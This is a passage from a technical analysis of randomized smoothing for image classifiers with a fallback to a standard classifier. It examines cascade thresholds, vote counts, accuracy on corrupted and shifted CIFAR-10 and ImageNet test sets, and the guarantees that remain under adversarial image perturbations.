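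| Cascade, original denoiser | 5.0 | 14.5 | 83.6–85.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Cascade, anti-consistency loss only | 4.7 | 11.4 | 86.7–88.6 | – | – |
| Cascade, both losses | 3.6 | 16.8 | 81.3–83.2 | 90.1 | 82.9 |

Both figures from the settings tests fall inside their ranges, but neither figure from the main results does. The 87.3% for σ = 1.0 is too low. Using only 100 votes can't explain this, because with fewer votes, confident errors become abstentions, which reduces the number of wrong answers. The low figure is a second sign that the single-level scores follow a different rule.

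If the breakdown is right, cascading at the default threshold lowers the accuracy of the system with a fallback by between 5.0 and 8.8 percentage points. Certified accuracy at r = 0, however, rises from 48.6% to 80.5%. This trade-off is expected on ordinary images because, without the lower levels, every image that fails the vote at σ = 1.0 goes to a classifier that is right 98.1% of the time. The cascade classifies most of those images itself, less accurately, but it can attach a certificate to each answer.

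The standard classifier does well on the few images that the cascade still passes to it. In the settings tests, the cascade with both losses reached 82.9% accuracy with fallback and 79.6% certified accuracy at r = 0. The difference of 3.3 percentage points comes from the fallback, which correctly classified about nine in ten of the images on which the cascade abstained (3.6% of the total). These images are harder than average, and there are too few of them for the fallback to make up for the cascade's confident errors on 16.8% of images.

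### How the number of votes changes the score

The 90.1% and 82.9% in the last row appear to describe the same cascade, since the certified accuracies beside them agree at every radius that both tables cover. The two figures probably differ because the cascade used different numbers of votes. The main results use 100 votes, while 82.9% fits the error breakdown only if the cascade used about as many votes as it did for certification (10,000). Jeong and Shin do not give a separate vote count for the settings tests.

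Fewer votes can raise the score because a class then needs a larger share of them to pass the test. The table shows how often an image would pass at σ = 1.0, assuming the first round of votes identified the leading class correctly.

| True smoothed confidence | 100 votes | 1,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | under 1% | 3% | 82% |
| 0.55 | 2% | about 50% | nearly always |
| 0.60 | 13% | nearly always | nearly always |
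| 0.70 | 84% | nearly always | nearly always |
| 0.80 | nearly always | nearly always | nearly always |

With 100 votes, most images with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.65 fail the test. A cascade retries them at a lower noise level and, if they fail again, uses the standard classifier's label. Smoothed predictions in this confidence range are wrong unusually often. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, Cohen and colleagues likewise found that most of the extra answers gained by raising the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 were wrong.

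For the cascade with both losses to reach 90.1%, at least two fifths of the confident errors seen with 10,000 votes must have become abstentions or correct answers at a lower level. That is a large share, but a direct test of the threshold supports it. In the cascade with the original denoiser, raising p0 from 0.50 to 0.65 lifts accuracy with fallback from 84.8% to 92.5%. This gain of 7.7 points is close to the 7.2-point difference between 82.9% and 90.1%.

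No single setting gives both figures in the main table's row for this cascade. With 10,000 votes, the cascade gets 79.6% certified accuracy at r = 0 and about 82.9% accuracy with fallback. With 100 votes, it may get 90.1% accuracy, but with fewer certificates and much smaller radii, because 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 1.5σ.

Raising the threshold is also better than drawing few votes. With 100 votes, an image with a confidence of 0.66 passes about half the time, so it may get a smoothed label on one run and a standard label on the next. A higher threshold with many votes makes the choice between the two classifiers far more repeatable. Either way, accuracy improves only if the standard classifier labels the images it receives better than the smoothed classifier would, which is likely on clean CIFAR-10 images but not guaranteed elsewhere.

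### The abstention threshold

Jeong and Shin tested ten values of p0 on CIFAR-10, using a cascade with σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 and the original denoiser. The table shows six of those p0 values, with accuracies in percent.

| Threshold p0 | Accuracy with fallback | Certified, r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 52.8 | 37.2 | 21.7 | 8.5 |
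| 0.60 | 90.7 | 83.9 | 52.7 | 34.5 | 16.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.70 | 94.1 | 83.0 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.80 | 96.0 | 79.5 | 47.6 | 25.0 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 97.2 | 72.1 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 97.8 | 65.5 | 38.6 | 16.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

How much certified accuracy a higher threshold loses depends on the radius. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 adds 9.3 points of accuracy with fallback. At radius 0.25, this lowers certified accuracy only from 52.8% to 52.6%, but at radius 1.0 it removes nearly half of the correct certified answers. The default threshold is therefore a poor choice for anyone who needs protection only against very small changes. Going beyond 0.90 is a poor trade at any radius, since the last step gains 0.6 points of accuracy and loses 6.6 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.

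As the threshold rises, certified accuracy at r = 0 first increases from 81.1% to 83.9%, because a cascade can correct some errors. For example, an image that receives a wrong answer at σ = 1.0 with a confidence of 0.55 is classified again under lighter noise once the threshold is 0.60, and the new answer may be right. With a single noise level, a higher threshold could only lower certified accuracy.

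Accuracy falls most at large radii because a threshold p0 above one half subtracts σΦ⁻¹(p0) from the answering level's radius, as in the formula given earlier. This loss grows with the noise level. At p0 = 0.70 it is 0.52 for σ = 1.0 but only 0.13 for σ = 0.25. The formula also explains the zero in the last row. With 10,000 votes, the largest radius that σ = 1.0 can certify is about 3.20, and a threshold of 0.95 subtracts 1.64, which leaves 1.55.

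Jeong and Shin suggest setting a separate threshold for each noise level but don't test it. The proof of the cascade's radius would still hold with each level's own threshold in place of p0. A high threshold at σ = 1.0 would stop many confident errors before they block the lower levels, and a low one at σ = 0.25 would preserve the modest radii available there.

The fine-tuning settings also change accuracy with fallback, though less than the threshold does. At a threshold of p0 = 0.50, the cascade scores 84.8% with the original denoiser and 82.9% after the default fine-tuning. Giving the anti-consistency loss eight times its default weight raises the fine-tuned score to 86.1% but lowers certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 25.0% to 21.4%. With the threshold at 0.55, the original denoiser reaches 87.9% accuracy with fallback and 19.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, without further training.

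Combining the smoothed vote with the standard classifier's scores on every image, instead of choosing one of the two, can also close the gap. Jeong and Shin's version gets 98.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, practically the same as the standard classifier, but they give no certificate for the combined prediction.

### Running costs

Jeong and Shin needed about 10 seconds to process each CIFAR-10 image at one noise level, with 10,000 votes on a single A100 graphics card. The earlier figure of five minutes per ImageNet image is for eight older V100 cards. At these speeds, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 28 hours. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 174 days, so experiments with this many votes usually use a small sample of them.

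In Sun and colleagues' timings on different hardware, the three-level cascade took 1.44 times as long as a single level, close to Jeong and Shin's figure of about 1.5. A higher threshold increases the running time, because more images fail at σ = 1.0 and need another vote.

Running time is roughly proportional to the number of votes. A test that uses 100 votes, plus another 100 for the first guess, would take about 0.2 seconds per level on CIFAR-10 and 6 seconds on ImageNet.

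### Newer results

Later work has concentrated on certified accuracy. Sun and colleagues (ICLR 2026) do not report accuracy with fallback, but their results provide a check on the certified figures. They ran the cascade on CIFAR-10 with Jeong and Shin's fine-tuned denoiser, the same three noise levels, 10,000 votes and a different classifier. Their certified accuracy was 76.5% at radius 0 and 21.3% at radius 1.0, compared with Jeong and Shin's 79.6% and 25.0%. The results are similar but somewhat lower, which may be due to the different classifier.

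The choice of classifier makes a much larger difference on ImageNet. At σ = 1.0, Jeong and Shin's smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 30.6% at r = 0, while Sun and colleagues report 56.0% at the same noise level with BEiT, a larger network. The gap between 30.6% and 77.2% in the first table is therefore partly due to the classifier's poor accuracy on heavily denoised images. With a stronger classifier, fewer images would need the fallback.

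How these figures compare with older ones also depends on the system. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues correctly certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. The fine-tuned three-level cascade correctly certifies 44.0% at that radius, because it trades some accuracy at middle-sized radii for accuracy at very large ones. Sun and colleagues' noise-level selector reaches 60.6% at radius 0.5.

Certified accuracy is still well below standard accuracy. The highest certified accuracy on ImageNet at r = 0 in Sun and colleagues' comparison is 75.0%, while BEiT alone labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. A fallback is therefore still useful with current methods.

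### Choosing the settings

The three main settings interact, so a designer should choose them together, on validation images that are not part of the final test:

1. Decide which radius matters and how much accuracy the system may lose relative to the standard classifier.
2. Rule out settings that cannot reach that radius. The largest possible radius is about σ(3.2 − Φ⁻¹(p0)) with 10,000 votes and σ(1.5 − Φ⁻¹(p0)) with 100. For a radius of 0.5 at p0 = 0.70, σ = 0.25 is enough with 10,000 votes, but with 100 votes even σ = 0.5 falls just short.
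3. Run the vote once at every candidate noise level, with the largest affordable number of copies. Save the label of each noisy copy, along with the standard prediction.
4. Replay the saved labels under different thresholds and combinations of noise levels. Using only the first 100 or 1,000 labels shows the effect of a smaller vote without running the networks again.
5. Among the settings that lose no more accuracy than allowed, take the one with the highest certified accuracy at the chosen radius. If two are close, take the cheaper one.
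6. Fix the settings, then measure the system on the test set with exactly the number of votes it will use in practice.

In the threshold table, for example, a designer who can accept a loss of four points from 98.1% would choose p0 = 0.70. This setting gives 52.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 but only 12.2% at radius 1.0. A designer who needs the larger radius might prefer a single high noise level with a fallback, or a system like ACES that certifies the choice between the networks.

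### What to report

The conflicts in the published figures were hard to trace because the results leave out some of the details below. A full report of a system with a fallback would give:

- the standard classifier's accuracy on the same test images
- accuracy with fallback and certified accuracy at several radii, all from the same run
- the abstention rate and the share of images with confident errors
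- the accuracy of both classifiers on the answered images, and of the standard classifier on the abstained ones
- the noise levels, the threshold at each level, the number of votes in each round, and the error rate with any correction for multiple tests
- the rule for answering, such as PREDICT or CERTIFY
- the number of test images and the margin of error
- the average and longest time per image, and the hardware

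## Accuracy on corrupted and shifted test data

Standard classifiers make few errors on ordinary images, so smoothing can't correct many. Smoothing could help more on shifted data if noise, fog or an unusual drawing style causes more errors in the standard classifier than in the smoothed one. In 2023, Jeong and Shin measured accuracy with fallback on four shifted test sets, but they list the standard classifier's accuracy on only one, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The standard classifier scored 93.4% on that set, and a two-level cascade with fallback scored 89.1%. The cascade did better than the standard classifier on four of the 15 corruptions, most clearly on random noise.

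### The four test sets

CIFAR-10-C consists of altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. It has 15 corruptions at five severities each, which makes 75 versions of the test set:

- noise: Gaussian, shot (stronger in bright areas) and impulse (scattered extreme pixel values)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

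CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 new photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its makers collected them from Tiny Images, a larger archive, and tried to match the original test set as closely as possible. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 mislabeled them.

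ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for each dataset Jeong and Shin let the classifiers choose only among that dataset's 200. This makes the task easier, so the scores are not directly comparable with accuracy on ImageNet itself.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, and natural if the test images are unmodified. By this definition CIFAR-10-C is synthetic and the other three sets are natural. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. A good score on CIFAR-10-C is therefore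 weak evidence that a classifier will do well on photographs from a new source.

### Scores on CIFAR-10-C

The table gives accuracy with fallback in percent, and the change from ordinary CIFAR-10 images in percentage points.

| System | CIFAR-10-C | Change | CIFAR-10.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier alone | 93.4 | −4.7 | – | – |
| σ = 0.25, original denoiser | 88.8 | −4.0 | 67.6 | −25.2 |
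| σ = 0.25, fine-tuned denoiser | 89.4 | −5.1 | 69.2 | −25.3 |
| σ = 0.50, original denoiser | 84.9 | −3.9 | 64.3 | −24.5 |
| σ = 1.00, original denoiser | 83.2 | −4.1 | 73.0 | −14.3 |
| Cascade 0.25–0.50, fine-tuned | 89.1 | −3.4 | 78.5 | −14.0 |
| Cascade 0.25–1.00, fine-tuned | 86.9 | −3.2 | 74.5 | −15.6 |

Most of the fallback systems lose slightly less accuracy than the standard classifier when images are corrupted, but they are less accurate on both ordinary and corrupted images. Taori and colleagues warn about comparing models by how much accuracy they lose. In their example, a model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift loses less than one that falls from 90% to 76%, but the second is still more accurate on the shifted images.

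Relative robustness is the change in a model's accuracy on shifted data when a developer adds a protective method. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the level predicted from its ordinary accuracy, using a curve fitted to standard models. A useful method should improve both. The two-level cascade is 4.3 points less accurate than the standard classifier on shifted data, so its relative robustness is −4.3 points. Its effective robustness could be positive, but calculating it would require a fitted curve for CIFAR-10-C.

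Taori and colleagues found a similar split in adversarially trained networks. They tested the networks on short runs of video frames that people can barely tell apart, and scored each network on its worst frame in each run. On one video test set, the networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, and they were steadier from frame to frame. But the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary network.

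### The unexplained drop on CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10.1 causes much larger drops than CIFAR-10-C, although it should be the mildest of the four shifts. At σ = 0.25, accuracy with fallback falls from 92.8% to 67.6%. The sampling margin on 2,000 images is about two points, so chance cannot explain the drop. Jeong and Shin do not explain it either.

The scores also conflict, as they did on ordinary images. A cascade should repeat the confident errors of its highest level, but with the fine-tuned denoiser, σ = 0.50 alone scores 63.7% and the cascade scores 78.5%. Both figures can be right under one scoring rule only if the standard classifier is wrong on at least 14.8% of CIFAR-10.1. It is wrong on only 1.9% of CIFAR-10 and 6.6% of CIFAR-10-C.

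As suggested earlier, different scoring rules could explain the gap between these two systems, but they would not explain why the cascade itself loses 14 points. We can't draw a conclusion about smoothing from the CIFAR-10.1 figures until someone reruns the released code and scores the standard classifier on the same images.

### Renditions and hard photographs

The ImageNet results, again in percent, show a moderate spread on ImageNet-R and a wider one on ImageNet-A.

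| System | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, original denoiser | 69.3 | 35.3 |
| σ = 0.50, original denoiser | 67.5 | 32.3 |
| σ = 1.00, original denoiser | 64.3 | 32.0 |
| Cascade 0.25–0.50, original | 69.6 | 41.3 |
| Cascade 0.25–0.50, fine-tuned | 69.8 | 41.7 |
| Cascade 0.25–1.00, fine-tuned | 69.5 | 40.8 |

Without the standard classifier's accuracy on these two sets, we can tell which smoothed system did best but not whether smoothing helped. Fine-tuning the denoiser made almost no difference. The 0.4-point gain on ImageNet-A is smaller than the margin of sampling error, which would be at least 1.1 points even if Jeong and Shin tested on all 7,500 images.

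The fine-tuned two-level cascade gains 9.4 points over σ = 0.50 alone on ImageNet-A but only 2.3 on ImageNet-R. Part of the larger gain may come from how ImageNet-A's images were selected. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet do little better than chance on ImageNet-A, but that above that level, ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy. All the systems in the table exceed a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy of about 76%, so a modest gain in ordinary accuracy could bring a large one on ImageNet-A without any special robustness. The suspected difference in scoring rules could also exaggerate the cascade's lead.

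### Results by corruption

Jeong and Shin report CIFAR-10-C scores for each corruption, averaged over the five severities. The table lists the corruptions from hardest to easiest for the standard classifier. The cascade uses σ = 0.25 and 0.50 with the fine-tuned denoiser. "Combined" is a different system, explained below, that uses both classifiers on every image.

| Corruption | Standard | σ = 0.50 with fallback | Cascade with fallback | Cascade minus standard | Combined |
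|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 83.7 | 85.8 | 89.0 | +5.3 | 90.9 |
| Glass blur | 85.7 | 83.6 | 87.3 | +1.6 | 89.9 |
| JPEG compression | 88.5 | 85.8 | 89.3 | +0.8 | 91.6 |
| Shot noise | 88.7 | 86.9 | 90.1 | +1.4 | 93.0 |
| Pixelation | 91.0 | 86.4 | 90.4 | −0.6 | 94.2 |
| Elastic distortion | 94.7 | 85.4 | 89.7 | −5.0 | 95.3 |
| Motion blur | 95.0 | 86.8 | 89.6 | −5.4 | 95.2 |
| Frost | 96.0 | 83.6 | 89.4 | −6.6 | 96.6 |
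| Zoom blur | 96.1 | 86.0 | 90.7 | −5.4 | 96.3 |
| Snow | 96.1 | 85.2 | 89.9 | −6.2 | 96.2 |
| Impulse noise | 96.4 | 88.7 | 91.5 | −4.9 | 96.5 |
| Defocus blur | 96.8 | 87.3 | 90.7 | −6.1 | 96.8 |
| Fog | 97.0 | 78.9 | 86.0 | −11.0 | 96.8 |
| Contrast | 97.5 | 75.7 | 81.2 | −16.3 | 97.4 |
| Brightness | 97.8 | 87.8 | 91.1 | −6.7 | 97.7 |
| Average | 93.4 | 84.9 | 89.1 | −4.3 | 95.0 |

(The main text of the paper gives the cascade's average as 88.8%, but both of its tables give 89.1%.)

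The cascade beats the standard classifier on the four corruptions that hurt the standard classifier most, and nearly ties with it on the fifth. The cascade's accuracy stays between 87.3% and 91.5% on all corruptions except fog and contrast, so whether it wins depends mostly on how much the corruption hurts the standard classifier. The standard classifier was pretrained extensively on captioned images, and a weaker one would probably leave more errors for smoothing to correct.

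Jeong and Shin tested 1,000 images at each severity, or 5,000 per corruption. For an accuracy near 89%, the margin of error is about ±0.9 points, or more if the five severities use the same photographs. The small gains on JPEG compression and pixelation could therefore be due to chance, but the 5.3-point gain on Gaussian noise could not.

### Why smoothing helps with noise and hurts with low contrast

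The gap in accuracy between the cascade and the standard classifier equals the share of images that the smoothed classifier answers, multiplied by its lead in accuracy on those images. Because that share is at most one, the smoothed answers on contrast-reduced images were at least 16.3 points less accurate than the standard classifier's answers to the same images. If the smoothed classifier answered only 80% of the contrast-reduced images, the difference on those it answered was about 20 points. On images with Gaussian noise, its answers were at least 5.3 points more accurate than the standard classifier's.

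Noise in the test image makes little difference to a smoothed classifier because the method adds much more of its own. The standard deviations of independent Gaussian noises combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If an image already carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, adding noise at σ = 0.50 gives a total of √(0.01 + 0.25), or about 0.51. The base classifier's task is therefore almost the same as on a clean image. The standard classifier has no denoiser, so the corruption affects it fully.

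Low contrast has the opposite effect. Suppose a corruption shrinks every pixel's difference from the average brightness to 40% of its original size. The smoothed classifier's added noise at σ = 0.50 then hides as much of the picture as noise at σ = 1.25 (0.50/0.4) would at full contrast. The cascade's lower level of 0.25 becomes equivalent to 0.625. The standard classifier adds no noise, so it can still use the weakened differences between pixels. Fog also lowers contrast by spreading a pale haze over the picture.

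Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) explain the weakness in terms of frequency in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. A low-frequency change, such as haze, varies slowly across an image, while a high-frequency change, such as grain, varies from pixel to pixel. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies, so the noise mainly disturbs fine detail. Training with this noise therefore teaches a network to ignore grain but exposes it to little change like haze.

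In one test on CIFAR-10, wave patterns of a single frequency, all with a Euclidean length of 4, were added to the test images. For three ways of training a smoothed classifier, the average certified radius (ACR) stayed below 0.3 when the pattern had a low or middle frequency, and it was much higher for high-frequency patterns. Since the patterns were all the same length, their frequency must have caused the difference.

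On CIFAR-10-C, however, frequency explains only part of the results. Sun, Mehra and colleagues class fog, contrast, brightness, snow and frost as low-frequency corruptions. For a network trained with plain noise at σ = 0.25, they report an ACR of 0.461 on ordinary images, 0.187 on fog and 0.137 on contrast, but 0.439 on brightness, which is higher than on any middle-frequency corruption. Jeong and Shin's cascade also does badly on fog and contrast but scores about 90% on brightness, snow and frost. Both sets of results fit loss of contrast better than low frequency alone.

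The difficulty with fog and contrast images comes from the smoothing. The standard classifier gets 97% or more of them right, and Sun, Mehra and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness without certificates also stayed accurate on them.

### Does the smoothed classifier abstain more under shift?

A fallback would work best if the smoothed classifier abstained whenever a corruption made it unreliable. The published accuracies set an upper limit on how many of the cascade's mistakes the abstention rule could have caught, but we can't tell from them how often the cascade abstained on corrupted images.

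The cascade misclassified 18.8% of contrast-reduced images. The standard classifier misclassified 2.5% of them, so the fallback can account for at most 2.5 points of the cascade's errors. The other errors, at least 16.3 points, must come from the smoothed classifier. By the same calculation, the smoothed classifier gave wrong answers on between 11.0% and 14.0% of fog images and between 5.6% and 7.5% of ordinary images.

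Lower contrast thus more than doubled the share of images for which the smoothed classifier gave a wrong label instead of abstaining. Its abstention rate may also have risen, but not enough to prevent these errors. This may be because the denoiser fills in missing detail consistently, so most noisy copies of a faint image get the same wrong label.

This limits how useful the abstention rate is as a warning after deployment. An operator can track it without knowing the true labels, and a sudden rise would be a reason to inspect the inputs. But a steady rate would offer little reassurance, because confident errors could still be increasing.

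A rule that also considers how sure the network is about each noisy copy might catch more errors. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, let the base classifier return "uncertain" for a noisy copy when a score such as entropy exceeds a threshold. They then derive two certified radii:

- Within one radius, the smoothed classifier keeps the same label and stays confident.
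- Within the other, it either keeps the same label or becomes uncertain, so a change of that size cannot produce a confident wrong label.

The second kind of radius was up to 20.93% larger on CIFAR-10 than the radius of a model that cannot reject inputs. This is possible because some votes for rival classes become "uncertain" votes, which leaves the runner-up with fewer votes. In a system with a fallback, only the first kind of radius protects the final label, since an uncertain result would send the image to the standard classifier.

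Däubener and colleagues also report that using uncertainty helps a smoothed classifier recognize out-of-distribution data, by which they mean inputs from outside the model's classes, such as a picture of a guitar given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. A foggy photograph of a dog still belongs to a known class, so this result does not establish whether the classifier will abstain on corrupted images.

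### Studies that count abstentions as errors

Other studies of smoothed classifiers on corrupted images measure certificates and have no fallback. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, introduced a training method called CAT-RS, which adapts to how well the network copes with noise on each training image. It makes four noisy copies of the image and checks how many the network labels correctly:

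- If the network gets some of them wrong, training concentrates on the easier copies, because forcing the network to learn hopelessly noisy ones could harm its accuracy elsewhere.
- If the network gets all of them right, an additional loss applies. The method searches near each copy for a more difficult noise pattern and trains the network on the worst one it finds.

They compared it with other training methods at σ = 0.25, using 100,000 votes per image. The table gives certified accuracy at r = 0, in percent, counting every abstention as an error. The MACER method adds a reward for larger certified radii.

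| Training method | Ordinary images | CIFAR-10-C average | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 76.6 | 64.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 52.4 | 39.4 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 73.2 | 49.2 | 35.6 |
| MACER | 79.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 53.8 | 42.8 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 70.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 51.4 | 37.8 |

CAT-RS is 6.2 points less accurate on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. Plain noise training loses about twice as much, although the two methods are almost equally accurate on ordinary images. CAT-RS was the most accurate of seven methods on 11 of the 15 corruptions, but not on fog or contrast, where no method scored above 54%. Jeong and colleagues tested 100 images at each severity, or 500 per corruption, which gives a margin of error of about four points for each corruption. The differences between methods on fog and contrast are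 mostly within that margin, but all the methods score lower on these two corruptions than on the others by much more than four points.

These figures don't determine accuracy with a fallback. CAT-RS failed to certify a correct answer on 62.2% of contrast-reduced images, but the table doesn't show how many of those failures were wrong answers and how many were abstentions. Suppose the fallback is a standard classifier that gets 97.5% of these images right. The combined system would score 37.8% if all the failures were wrong answers, because the fallback would never run, and at least 97.5% if they were all abstentions.

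Improving certificates can also make a system with a fallback less accurate. Sun, Mehra and colleagues tried to fix the weakness at low frequencies with FourierMix, which randomly alters the strength and position of the wave patterns in the training images. Together with a loss that rewards consistent predictions, it raised the average ACR from 0.363 to 0.460 on CIFAR-10-C, and the ACR on fog from 0.187 to 0.275.

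Most of that gain came from consistency training, which reached 0.439 without FourierMix. On ImageNet-C, a similarly corrupted version of ImageNet, consistency training raised the ACR from 0.256 to 0.395, and FourierMix added at most 0.004. But in Jeong and Shin's experiments with a fallback, consistency training was worse than plain noise training on CIFAR-10-C at every noise level, scoring 84.7% against 88.3% at σ = 0.25 and 61.3% against 72.4% at σ = 1.0. The two papers use different networks, but Jeong and Shin's results on ordinary images at σ = 1.0 show the same conflict.

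The choice of corruptions also affects the comparison. Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a standard recipe for varying training images, as well. It raised the average ACR on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372, but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second set with ten different corruptions. They suspect that AutoAugment helped on CIFAR-10-C because its image changes overlap with that set's corruptions.

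### Combining the votes with the standard classifier's scores

Unlike a fallback, the combination that Jeong and Shin tried can correct the smoothed classifier's confident errors, because it uses both classifiers on every image. For each class y, the score is

score(y) = 0.9 × log(smoothed probability of y) + log(standard probability of y),

and the system returns the class with the highest score. (The published formula has one more term, for how common each class is. They assume all classes are equally common, so this term does not affect the ranking.) The smoothed probability is the class's share of the noisy votes.

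Suppose the vote is 80% "dog" and 20% "cat", while the standard classifier gives "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.10. Converting the scores back to probabilities gives "cat" about 0.72, so the answer is "cat", as the standard classifier predicted. If the standard classifier gave "cat" only 0.60 and "dog" 0.40, the answer would be "dog". The smoothed vote changes the answer mainly when the standard classifier is unsure. A fallback system would return "dog" in both cases, because the vote has a clear majority.

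The combination, which used votes from the two-level cascade, scored 95.0% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 93.4% for the standard classifier alone. On ordinary images, the two scored 98.0% and 98.1%, respectively. The combination scored 97.4% on contrast-reduced images, so it avoided nearly all the accuracy loss that smoothing caused in the fallback system. Gaussian noise, shot noise, glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression account for about 94% of its total gain over the standard classifier. On the other ten corruptions, the two are within 0.6 points of each other.

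Anyone implementing the formula has to decide how to handle classes that receive no votes, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and such a class could never win, however confident the standard classifier was. Jeong and Shin describe the smoothed term in words as a mixture of the vote and a uniform distribution over the classes. An ordinary weighted average of the two would avoid the problem by giving a class with no votes a small positive probability (0.01 with ten classes).

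The combined label has no certificate, even when it matches the certified label from the vote. A certificate limits how far a small change to the image can shift the vote, but nothing limits how far the same change can shift the standard classifier's score. With an 80–20 vote for "dog", the standard classifier can overturn the result by giving "cat" about 3.5 times the probability of "dog". Even with a 99–1 vote, a ratio of about 63 is enough, and an ordinary network under attack can easily reach that ratio in favor of a wrong class. Bai and colleagues' mixing method avoids this problem by averaging probabilities instead of adding logarithms.

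A system could still return both the combined label, as its best guess, and the smoothed label with its certified radius. If the two labels disagreed, the user would have to choose between the one more likely to be correct and the one with the certificate.

### Certificates that cover a corruption or a shift

The certificates discussed so far apply to small changes of any kind. For a corruption with a known form, smoothing can certify much larger changes by adding random amounts of that corruption. Suppose a system repeatedly brightens or darkens the whole image by a random amount, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If we ignore pixels that reach the limits of the brightness scale, the usual theorem applies, with the size of the brightness shift in place of Euclidean distance. If the winning class has probability 0.9, no uniform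 brightness shift smaller than 0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 0.26, can change the answer.

On a CIFAR-10 image, that shift has a Euclidean length of about 14, several times the largest radius that ordinary smoothing certified in the experiments above. But the certificate covers only uniform brightness changes. Sun, Mehra and colleagues note that guarantees of this type exist for known changes such as rotation and brightness, and that their own tests concern unanticipated corruptions.

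A guarantee can also cover the average accuracy over a shifted test set, not the answer for one image. Suppose every shifted image is an altered version of an ordinary one with the same true class, and the average Euclidean distance between the two is d. The chance that the base classifier labels a single noisy copy correctly, averaged over the test set, can then fall by at most

2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.

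This follows from the overlap between two clouds of Gaussian noise whose centers are a given distance apart. The bound grows more and more slowly as the distance increases, so it also holds for the average distance, even if some images move further than others. At σ = 0.50 and an average distance of d = 0.25, accuracy on noisy copies can fall by at most about 20 percentage points, so accuracy of 80% could not fall below about 60%.

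The bound is useless for most visible corruptions. Even for the 5% brightening described earlier, it allows a loss of 99.5 points. It also applies to labels from single noisy copies, so it does not directly bound the accuracy of a majority vote or of a system with a fallback. Collections of new images, such as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-A, have no originals from which to measure the distance. For these, and for corruptions nobody has modeled in advance, a designer has to measure the accuracy of both the whole system and the standard classifier on the same shifted images.

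## What an attacker can do when the system falls back

An attacker picks the most harmful change to an image, whereas fog and JPEG compression alter it without regard to the classifier. A system with a fallback gives the attacker two networks to target. If the attacker knows how the whole system works and can change an image by up to 0.5 in Euclidean length, the remaining protection depends on which network answers and, if the answer is certified, on its radius.

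### What each kind of answer guarantees

If the smoothed classifier answers with a certified radius of at least 0.5, no change the attacker can make will alter its prediction. After deployment, the system receives only one version of an image, which an attacker may already have altered. If the system certifies that version at radius 0.5, the original lies within the radius and would have received the same label, so even if the label is wrong, the attacker did not cause the error.

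A change larger than the certified radius may make another class win or leave no class with a majority. Suppose that at σ = 0.5 the smoothed classifier gives the correct class probability 0.65 and every other class at most 0.10. The correct class could lose its majority at a distance of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.65), or 0.19, but no other class can gain one before 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.90), or 0.64. Between those distances, a system without a fallback might return no label, but it would not return a wrong one. A system with a fallback loses this protection because it sends the altered image to the standard classifier as soon as no class has a majority.

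A fallback answer is not guaranteed to withstand even the smallest alteration. An attacker needs only a small alteration that fools the standard classifier and keeps the noisy vote divided. A correct fallback answer on an unaltered photograph does not show how the standard classifier will respond to an attack.

Accuracy with fallback adds these unprotected answers to the certified ones. In Jeong and Shin's ImageNet results at σ = 1.0 with the original denoiser, accuracy with fallback is 77.2% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 25.8%. Against changes of up to 0.5, the true accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures. (The limits are approximate because of the different vote counts noted earlier.)

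### Why exact probabilities would keep certificates intact

If the system could compute the smoothed confidence exactly, adding a fallback would not weaken any certificate, even if the standard classifier were wrong on every image. At the default threshold, the smoothed classifier abstains only when no class has more than half the probability. The certified radius is the distance within which the winning class keeps more than half, so the smoothed classifier never abstains inside it and the fallback never runs there.

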